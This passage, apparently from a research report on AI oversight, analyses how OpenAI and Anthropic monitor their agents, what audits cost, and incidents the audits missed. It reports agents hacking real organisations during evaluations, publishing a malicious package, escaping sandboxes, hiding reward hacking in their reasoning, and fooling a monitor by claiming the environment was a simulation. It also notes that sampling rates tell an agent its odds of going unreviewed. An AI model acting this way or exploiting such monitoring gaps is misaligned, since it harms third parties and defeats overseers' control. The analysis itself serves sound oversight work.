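Until the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and the reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models. It did not monitor every training run and evaluation in which a model used tools, and the Hugging Face incident in July began in unmonitored evaluations.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new multi-stage design in which activation probes run on every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including in ordinary use.

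OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that used tools.

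### Activation probes and the random 5%

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many concerning cases as possible, even if they raise many false alarms that each trigger a review by a full language model.

The probes learn from examples what to look for, and OpenAI is still evaluating whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. OpenAI therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag, so that it can estimate how much they miss.

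Each bad action found in a 5% sample represents about 20 that the probes missed. If the later layers find none in the sample, the probes could still have missed up to about 59 bad actions, with 95% confidence. That limit rises to about 118 if the later layers recognise only half of the bad actions they examine.

The sample measures only the misbehaviour that the probes miss but the reviewer recognises. It catches few of the probes' misses directly, because 95% of them go unreviewed.

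One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's March post worried about publicising the rate at which a company monitors its models' outputs. An agent that knows the rate can't predict which actions will be sampled, but it could work out that an action the probes miss has a 95% chance of getting no further review. An agent that wanted to cause harm might accept those odds for a single catastrophic act. But outsiders can't judge the monitoring without such figures, which is why GovAI wants companies to publish them.

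Reinforcement learning runs for the most capable models and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which could mean that they would flag too much of this traffic or miss too much of it. Either way, OpenAI gives up the low-compute filter where it worries most about misbehaviour, and the reviewer has to read all of this traffic.

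### The model-based reviewer

The reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

The workloads that skip the probes are reviewed at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Reviews during a turn matter because an agent can work for hours before it hands back control. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, but an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds could still make 180 calls between reviews.

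The choice of reviewing model seems to affect the detection rate. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that used GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors that used GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. However, OpenAI had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol and acknowledges that this explains part of the advantage. Diario TI notes that the October post gives no detection rates. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how much the extra compute improves detection.

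Reading the chain of thought may not always help either. In the UK AISI test described earlier, a reviewer from the same model family missed more violations when it also read the agent's reasoning. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI raise a similar concern about human reviewers, in an analysis that Help Net Security summarises. When an agent submits code with an explanation of what it did and why, they say, a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to accept the stated intention.

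The same researchers point out that the monitor can fall behind the model it watches. When a company switches its agents to a new model, their behaviour changes at once, but the monitor keeps applying rules written for the old model until somebody updates them. Measured detection rates therefore go out of date. OpenAI's October post lists several ways it evaluates its monitors, including tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the system). The audits suit this problem best, since a recorded incident can only show how an earlier model behaved.

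### Investigators that reread the history and run code

If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent takes over. It can read transcripts from all of the audited agent's context windows, check what an evaluation was for and reconstruct the order of events. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

In these systems, r, the ratio of review compute to action compute, can rise well above 1. If the suspicious turn is the fiftieth in a session and the turns are about equally long, reading the whole history once takes about 50 times as much compute as that turn did, before the reviewer runs any code. The reviewer uses the extra compute on questions that it can't settle from recent text. For example, an agent that uses an administrator's password may have received permission 40 turns earlier, or it may have found the password in a file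 that it had no reason to open.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need an immediate response, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth researching, even if it poses no immediate danger. One investigator doing both jobs would need a single reporting threshold, and a threshold strict enough to avoid overloading the people on call would exclude many of the small failures that researchers want to study.

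### Network logs before a person gets the alert

For internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning, a further layer compares the agent's transcript with outside evidence, including network logs, other automatic system records, and information from earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For other workloads, the investigative agent can alert people directly.

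The logs give the audit an independent record, which more reading of the transcript can't provide. Employers' reports played the same role in the Danish tax study. For example, an agent may write that it ran the tests locally while the network log contains a connection to an outside server. But if the agent can edit the logs, or acts through a system that nobody logs, the investigator has only the transcript.

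High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. Responders can examine the affected systems and contain the problem, and some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. According to the August post, staff were expected to pause the activity themselves if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. OpenAI is now working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert in that time. In OpenAI's own replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape.

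False alarms limit how much of this response OpenAI can use. According to Diario TI, only alerts from training runs for the most capable models can reach someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours. OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic, though the reviewer still reads all of it and investigators can follow up on what it flags. An extra layer of investigation would be more useful to Codex users if it removed enough false alarms for OpenAI to switch the alerts back on.

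### Why a flag does not lower the reward

Christiano's proposals use audit results to train the model, but OpenAI deliberately doesn't use its monitoring that way. When a sample from reinforcement learning triggers a misalignment monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training.

Penalizing an agent for cheating can train it to hide the cheating. If the monitor relies on the agent admitting in its chain of thought that it is cheating, the agent can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing about it less, and training may favour whichever is easier. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in the reward while hiding this in their reasoning. Discarding the flagged samples would have a milder form of this effect, because the only cheating the model learned from would be what the monitor missed.

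If cheating earned a high reward and that reward is left unchanged, training strengthens the cheating. Flagging the cheating then helps only if someone acts on the flags in another way, such as by fixing the task that rewarded it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, says that the company tracks flags throughout a training run and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause it.

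Keeping the flags out of the reward also lets the monitor run alongside training, so the next update doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish.

### What escalation costs: an invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones. Let f be the share of actions that the probes flag, s the share of the remaining actions that the overseer samples, and e the share of reviewed actions that the reviewer passes to an investigator. The reviewer has cost ratio r₁ and the investigator r₂. Ignoring the probes' tiny cost,

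share reviewed = f + s(1 − f)

overhead = share reviewed × (r₁ + e × r₂)

Suppose the probes flag 3% of actions and the overseer samples 5% of the rest, so the reviewer receives 3% + 4.85% = 7.85% of all actions. The reviewer uses as much compute on each action as the agent did (r₁ = 1). It passes 2% of the actions it reads to an investigator, which uses 50 times as much compute on each as the agent did (r₂ = 50).

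| Stage | Actions examined, out of a million | Cost ratio r | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 1,000,000 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Reviewer | 78,500 | 1 | 7.85% |
| Investigator | 1,570 | 50 | 7.85% |
| Total | | | 15.7% |

In this design, half of the auditing compute goes to 0.16% of the actions. All the auditing uses less than a sixth as much compute as the agent's work, whereas investigating every action would use 50 times as much.

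The total overhead depends heavily on the early stages. If the probes flag 10% of actions instead of 3%, it rises to 29%. If the reviewer sends 10% of what it reads to the investigator instead of 2%, it rises to about 47%. A more thorough investigator also uses more compute, but the company can offset that by improving the reviewer. At r₂ = 100, the total stays at 15.7% if the reviewer sends on only 1%.

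The reviewer would probably pass on a far smaller share of the randomly sampled actions than of the flagged ones. If it passes on 5% of the flagged actions and 0.1% of the sampled ones, the total is still about 15.6%, and the random sample accounts for roughly a third of that but only about 49 of the 1,549 investigations. A manager looking for savings might cut the sample first, but the company would then lose its estimate of what the probes miss. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers list trimming monitoring rules that never flagged anything real as one of the ways oversight gradually weakens.

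Reviewing a workload without the probes takes much more compute. If the reviewer checks every action and still escalates 2%, the overhead is 200%. Even if it escalates only the same 1,570 cases per million, the overhead is about 108%. This is practical only where the reviewer uses much less compute than the agent, or where the workload is a small part of the total.

### What the expensive stage adds to detection

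An escalation design catches a bad action only if every stage passes it on. Suppose 100 of the million actions are bad and the probes flag 90 of them. The random sample adds, on average, 0.5 of the bad actions the probes missed. If the reviewer recognises 80% of these, it passes on about 72, and if the investigator confirms 90% of those, about 65 reach a person. Giving the investigator more compute could raise this to at most about 72.

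The investigator is more useful for reducing false alarms. The reviewer passed 1,570 cases to it, of which about 1,500 were harmless. If the investigator wrongly confirms 1% of those, people receive about 80 alerts, of which 65 are real. Without an investigator, they would receive all 1,570 alerts, of which fewer than one in 20 are real.

A good investigator can also raise the detection rate indirectly. Because the investigator will discard most false alarms, the company can let the probes and the reviewer flag more. If the reviewer recognised 95% of bad actions instead of 80%, about 77 would reach a person. The overhead would also rise, by an amount that depends on how many more harmless cases the reviewer flagged.

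### The reported 20%

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitored, and that this varied substantially between training and evaluation workloads. Inference means running a model rather than updating it, so the 20% is relative to only part of OpenAI's compute. If the monitored inference were 30% of the company's total compute, monitoring would add 6% to that total.

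OpenAI hasn't disclosed monitoring's real share of compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article reports a spokesperson as saying that the cost reflects internal research and that customers won't pay for it. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. That suggests a significant amount of compute but doesn't give the share.

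The estimate may also be out of date. OpenAI made it when the probes were new, before the October description, in which two important workloads go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit's and Diario TI's accounts of the October design give no newer figure, and neither does OpenAI's December post on measuring alignment. If the 20% still holds for workloads that skip the probes, the reviewer's r there must be below 0.2. A small reviewing model, or one that reads a long turn only once, might stay under that.

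The version for outside customers probably costs less per case. It covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, but it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and ask the user to review what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It doesn't cover every way of connecting to the models. OpenAI has also promised some customers not to keep their data, which can leave the monitor with less context and means investigators can't reread those customers' histories.

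### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic's published overhead figures come from a different kind of monitoring. Its Constitutional Classifiers check whether a user is getting dangerous help from the model, for example with a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains the classifiers on many example conversations, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the company allows and forbids.

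*Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checked what the user wrote and another checked the reply as the model produced it, so the system could stop a reply before it was finished. Both ran on all traffic. They added 23.7% to the compute used for inference and raised the refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

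The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens every exchange with low-compute activation probes and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. That classifier reads the reply together with the request, because a reply can look harmless by itself. The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute compared with running such a classifier on every exchange, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. Anthropic puts the additional compute at about 1%. If the larger classifier used as much compute per exchange as the whole first version did, that 1% would be enough to run it on about 4% of exchanges.

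Google DeepMind uses a similar design. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), both companies now use systems that start with a probe, which can protect against jailbreaks with orders of magnitude less compute than language-model classifiers need.

The 1% and OpenAI's 20% are for different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers have to decide within moments whether to block a reply, and the exchange usually contains the evidence. OpenAI's investigators have to establish what an agent did over hours and whether anyone authorised it. The published classifier design doesn't call for a stage that uses more compute than the model's own reply.

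Anthropic uses a separate system to review its agents' transcripts after the fact. Citing Anthropic's August risk report, Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) states that the monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch. This suggests a low r at that stage, unless the monitors read far more than the agents wrote. For part of the traffic, Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample. At that rate, as calculated earlier, it takes about 347 bad actions to have a 50% chance of catching one, even if every audit is perfect. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where it has monitoring, but it gives no percentages.

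### The cost of one investigation

Both companies report average overheads well below 100%, so on average these systems use less compute than the models they monitor. They can use more compute than a model only on the few cases that reach an investigator, and the published figures don't cover those cases. OpenAI doesn't say how much compute an investigation uses or how many it runs. The price of Anthropic's commercial code reviews is a poor guide to how much compute the company uses to investigate one of its own agents.

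The 20% figure sets an upper limit on the average cost ratio of an investigation. If OpenAI spent all of it on investigations, the ratio would be 0.2 divided by the share of actions investigated, which is 20 for one action in 100, 200 for one in 1,000, and 2,000 for one in 10,000. The true ratio must be lower because the reviewer uses part of the budget. Outsiders could calculate the true ratio if OpenAI published what share of actions it investigates and how much of the 20% goes to investigators.

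## Incident reports: what audits missed and what later searches found

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Neither company learned this from routine audits. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked, disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement.

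An audit system can miss a bad action because no person or model examined it (a failure of *coverage*), or because one did but didn't recognise it as bad (a failure of *depth*). Coverage depends on the audit rate p, and depth on the detection rate d. Using more compute for each audit can improve only depth, and it worsens coverage if it leaves money for fewer audits. An action here is usually one evaluation run, a test session in which a model works on a task alone, often for many hours.

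### Seven bad runs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment gave them access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

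The earliest of these runs dates from April. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since the evidence had been in the transcripts for months before Anthropic searched them.

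Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why nobody had. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The post gives no sampling rate. The 0.2% figure comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It applies to "other internal API traffic with one or more markers of using tools" (the API is the interface through which software sends requests to a model). The rate was 25% for potentially consequential tool calls from the most common coding agents.

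The claim that the incidents fell within the 0.2% of traffic is less certain than the 0.2% rate, because it comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document.

If each run had an independent 0.2% chance of a perfect audit, the detection formula gives about a 0.6% chance of catching at least one of three bad runs. At a 5% audit rate, the chance is about 14%. But there were seven bad runs, counting the four by Opus 4.7 separately and including one that Anthropic found later, which raises these chances to 1.4% and 30%. Anthropic would have had to audit about 35% of all its runs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the seven.

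These calculations assume that whole runs were sampled, but the quoted rate applies to API traffic, so Anthropic may have sampled individual requests instead. In that case, a 0.2% sample would have included about four of the roughly 1,880 actions Mythos 5 took in its run. About 165 of those actions fell between the start of the successful publishing attempt and the end of its use of stolen credentials, and the sample would have had a 28% chance of including at least one of them. The monitor would still have had to recognise the problem from that one request.

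The incidents also weaken an argument in the Risk Report. As thezvi summarises it, before a model succeeded once at causing serious harm, it would have to think about it so much that monitors would catch it at least once. He responds that Anthropic overlooked real break-ins until another company's disclosure prompted a search. The argument works only if the attempts fall where p is high. The incidents don't refute it, because Anthropic was writing about internal use of its models, where coverage was mostly better than in evaluations by outside partners. But the incidents show that a model can make several harmful attempts without any reaching a monitor.

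### The search that missed a set of transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The company relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A scan of those runs revealed a fourth incident, from January.

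In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. It then broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic didn't find out until about seven months later.

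The first search also left out some relevant runs. The company checked 141,006 runs, but a reader can't tell from that number how many the search missed.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages, much like an escalation design. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

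The scan found all four known cases, which is a useful but weak check on it. If the four were a random sample of such incidents, a scan that misses 53% of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic's staff also already knew what those four looked like. The first stage searched for internet access, so it would have missed an agent that sabotaged its work without going online.

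For the same reason, nobody can calculate from these cases how often audits miss incidents. The count of seven bad runs excludes any that nobody found. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since people found them through a victim's disclosure, visible damage or a search for one kind of behaviour. An incident that left no outside trace would be less likely to appear in a report like Anthropic's.

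### Actions with no record to search

The July search was possible because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case with no transcripts. An employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, and people found out because of the damage.

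Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record. A later audit wouldn't help, however large its budget. Keeping logs of everything and reading few of them is much safer than not logging, because a company can go back to the logs when it learns what to look for.

A longer gap involved people's use of the models. For nearly a year, until April 2026, contractors who rated and wrote training conversations used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting responsible also switched off the logging of flags, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic still had raw transcripts, and it later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during that period. The model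 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

Outside reviewers have found problems too, including gaps in OpenAI's coverage and, in work by METR (2026), weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a cyber evaluation with no active misalignment monitors. METR and OpenAI each published a report on it in August. METR investigated about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than in stealing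 the answers.

This was a failure of coverage, like Anthropic's, but random audits would have been much more likely to catch it. If each agent's session had an independent 0.2% chance of being audited, the overseer would read only two or three sessions on average and have a 75% chance of drawing at least one of the 700. At a 1% audit rate, the overseer would read about 12 sessions, and the chance would be 99.9%. These figures assume that one agent's session contains enough evidence to recognise the attack. The overseer would also have to read that session within a day or two, because an audit on 14 July would have come too late for Hugging Face.

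OpenAI later replayed the incident through its current monitoring system, which raised an alert over 30 hours before the point when the agents breached Hugging Face, leaving plenty of time to shut the evaluation down. However, this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the company had expanded its monitoring after the attack, when its engineers knew what behaviour the system had to catch. The replay is some evidence that d is now high for attacks of this kind. It can't show whether the monitors will be running on the next evaluation that needs them, or whether the people who receive the alert will act in time.

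The monitors soon had to handle a case their designers hadn't seen. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet address look-ups and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, though the query had already gone out, and the company stopped the run. This is better evidence than the replay, because the monitors were running at the time and nobody had chosen the test. But it is one success, and an escape that the monitors missed wouldn't have produced a report.

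### When the monitor accepts the model's excuse

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents if they had examined them. One of these monitors was the offline monitor from the Risk Report. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 to read an agent's actions and reasoning, and a second stage filters out false alarms. Anthropic found that this monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident, where it flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, where it flagged only about 1% of actions.

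The chain of thought caused the difference. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as a reason to permit the attack. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

Suppose Anthropic had sampled 0.2% of Mythos 5's actions and given them to this monitor. The chance of at least one flag in the whole run would be about 4% with a flag rate of 1%, and about 85% with a flag rate of 50%. These figures are rough because they treat the flags as independent. Removing the chain of thought increases the chance of a flag here as much as raising the sampling rate from 0.2% to 10% would, and it leaves the monitor less text to read.

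Reading the reasoning can still help a monitor. In the internal research model's run, the monitor raised flags only because the model had noticed the harm it caused and written about it. The tool calls and results alone didn't trigger the monitor. Like the UK AISI test described earlier, these cases support running one audit with the chain of thought and one without.

The second-stage filter can also discard real problems that the first stage flagged. It reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, but thezvi notes that in two cases it removed most of the true positives too. People then review about 50 of the remaining records a week.

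Human reviewers made a similar error with Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks. Automated monitors flagged tasks that a model could cheat on or couldn't solve honestly, and a person had to rule on each flag. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why they made these mistakes. Lack of time is a plausible reason, and if it was the main one, more review effort per flag would have helped.

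A monitor can also catch every incident but raise too many false alarms to be useful. The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions describe an attack. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag so much of the intended work.

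### A second audit of the same transcripts

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had treated real systems as part of the exercise, and had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It now thinks that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about possible harm. It also concedes that Claude's statements about its beliefs didn't justify such strong claims about what it actually believed.

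Both reports used the same transcripts, but the researchers had done much more work on them by the second. In one experiment, they showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of the total.

The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. At the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a tool result contained an explicit statement that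 the host was on the public internet.

The reruns also overturned an encouraging finding from July. The internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and Anthropic had cited this as grounds for cautious optimism because the model was the newest of the three. When the researchers reran it from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Rereading the original transcript could not have shown an auditor that the outcome was mostly luck.

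This is the clearest case among these incidents of extra compute improving an audit, through new evidence rather than closer reading. In the longer reruns, however, another Claude model made up the tools' replies, and the earlier part of the transcript contained the audited model's harmful behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Anthropic also relied on AI graders whose verdicts its staff couldn't fully check. The company found no single root cause.

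METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that initially lasts eight weeks. The seven runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, or 70 to 240 hours of the models' work in total. One investigator working full-time for those eight weeks would spend 320 hours on them.

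## Audit budgets at deployment scale

An investigator can spend weeks on seven evaluation runs already known to have gone wrong, but in ordinary operation a company has to set its audit budget before it knows which actions are bad. An action here is an agent session or, in the figures from software companies, a pull request.

### Many shallow audits or a few deep ones

Let B be the audit budget as a share of what the acting costs. The overhead of a random audit is p × r, so the budget buys an audit rate of B/r, and

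share of bad actions caught = (B/r) × d(r)

where d(r) is the detection rate of an audit with cost ratio r. The best depth is therefore the one with the highest d(r)/r, whatever the size of B. The exception is that the audit rate can't go above 100%. A company that already audits everything and has money left should make its audits deeper.

Here is an invented case with B = 20%.

| Kind of flaw | Cost ratio r | Audit rate | Detection rate d | Bad actions caught |
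|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Subtle | 5 | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Subtle | 50 | 0.4% | 90% | 0.36% |
| Obvious | 0.2 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

On a fixed budget, raising r, the ratio of audit compute to action compute, from 1 to 5 allows only a fifth as many audits but multiplies d, the chance that each one finds a subtle flaw, by eight. Raising r from 5 to 50 cuts the number of audits to a tenth and increases d by only an eighth. Deeper audits find more flaws in total only while d grows by a larger factor than r, which can't continue indefinitely because d can't exceed 100%. If audits at r = 5 catch 80% of subtle flaws, even perfect audits with r above 6.25 would catch fewer on the same budget.

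Detection can rise that steeply when an auditor needs a lot of preparation before it can find anything, such as building the program and reading the whole session. Obvious flaws need no such preparation, so a light check of everything catches far more of them than a thorough check of a small sample.

A company rarely knows whether its agents produce obvious or subtle flaws. Suppose both kinds are equally common and the light check never finds a subtle one. Moving the whole budget to audits at r = 5 would then make sense only if a subtle flaw did about 20 times as much harm as an obvious one. That may well be true of planted vulnerabilities.

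The audit depth that catches the most also deters the most, because deterrence depends on the same product of audit rate and detection rate. But deterrence can fail abruptly when that product falls below a threshold. If the penalty is 40 times the gain from cheating, the product has to exceed 2.5%. In the table, only the audits at r = 5 exceed this threshold for subtle flaws, and they would fall below it if the company halved the budget. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) proves a related result for agents that report their own type to an auditor with a fixed budget. Below a certain budget, every agent claims the highest type, and the auditor can do no better than spend its whole budget checking that claim.

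*DepthBenchCAD* (2026) provides some evidence that deeper audits can backfire. It studies audits of programs that models write for computer-aided design, where the aim is to estimate how good a model is rather than to catch a particular bad action. Under a fixed budget, more thorough audits could make that estimate less reliable because they left money for fewer tasks and fewer independent attempts. No single depth was best everywhere, and choosing depth and coverage jointly didn't consistently beat a good fixed depth. Calibration also costs money, so a company that wants to find its own d(r) curve will have to spend part of its audit budget measuring it.

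An overseer can also combine several kinds of check on one action. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for managing long-lived personal agents, includes a scheduler that chooses checks to maximise

chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)…

where each s is the chance that one check finds the problem. The scheduler adds checks in order of how much each reduces the logarithm of the chance of a miss per unit of cost. Suppose running the tests costs $1 and catches 50% of problems, a review by another model costs $4 and catches 80%, and a person costs $20 and catches 90%. The tests and the model together catch 90% for $5, as many as the person catches for four times the price. This holds only if the checks miss problems independently, which closely related models may not do. The scheduler also randomises its choices to keep them unpredictable.

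### What targeting changes

The calculation so far assumed that actions are picked for audit at random. Suppose instead that an activation probe flags 0.4% of actions, and that these contain 60% of the subtle flaws. Auditing all the flagged actions at r = 50 uses the whole 20% budget and catches 54% of the subtle flaws, compared with 0.36% when the same number of actions is picked at random.

At r = 5, auditing every flagged action uses only a tenth of the budget and catches 48%. Spending the rest on random audits of the other actions at r = 5 adds about one percentage point. Deep audits now do better, because the overseer has no flagged actions left to cover at r = 5.

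A third way to spend the money is to make the probe more sensitive. If flagging 4% of actions captured 75% of the subtle flaws, auditing all the flagged actions at r = 5 would also use the whole budget and would catch 60%. So a company should check how many more flaws a wider filter would help catch before paying for deeper audits.

Deep audits are worth the compute when shallower ones almost always miss the flaw, or when the overseer can identify a small group of actions that carries much of the potential harm. The high returns on auditing rich American taxpayers fit the second case, because more money was at stake in each audit.

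### A thousand false alarms a day

Compute is often easier to buy than people's time. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day, ten of them bad. If its monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each takes about 252 hours a day, the work of some 32 full-time reviewers, or about 44 if the company also wants weekend cover.

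If an automated investigator clears 95% of the false alarms and none of the nine real ones, about 59 alarms remain, few enough for two reviewers to read.

At r = 50, the investigator adds about 5% to the cost of acting. If reviewers earn $100 an hour, each alarm costs $25 to review by hand, and the investigator saves the company about $23,750 a day in wages. It saves money overall only if each investigation costs less than about $23.50. A company might accept a higher price because 30 skilled reviewers are hard to hire and software can respond at night.

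The flag rate in this example is realistic. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week. People review about 50 of these, which takes less than 13 hours at 15 minutes each. At that pace, reading all 100,000 would take 625 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's published figures imply that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions, a rate that would produce 10 to 100 escalations a day in the example.

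Computer security teams have faced the same problem for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, a share about 90 times smaller than in the example. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that people in such teams routinely miss critical signals and that 71% of them experience burnout.

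### Tired reviewers

Sending more actions to human reviewers can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares software that asks its reviewer about roughly five actions a day with software that asks about 500. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 minutes for each action at five a day but less than a minute at 500. In the paper's model, reviewers tire with every request and drift towards approving everything, so safety is highest when the software escalates only some of its actions.

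For example, suppose a looser threshold raises the share of bad actions that reach a reviewer from 80% to 95%, but the extra work lowers the reviewer's detection rate from 90% to 60%. The share caught falls from 72% to 57%. (These numbers are invented. The paper's own results come from a model applied to real scored data and not from watching people, so they don't show where the peak lies for an actual team.)

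The quality of review also determines how much of it a company needs. Suppose an agent handles a fraction a of its cases correctly, reviewers get a fraction h right, and the company wants a fraction Y right overall. If it picks cases for review at random, the share it has to review is

(Y − a)/(h − a)

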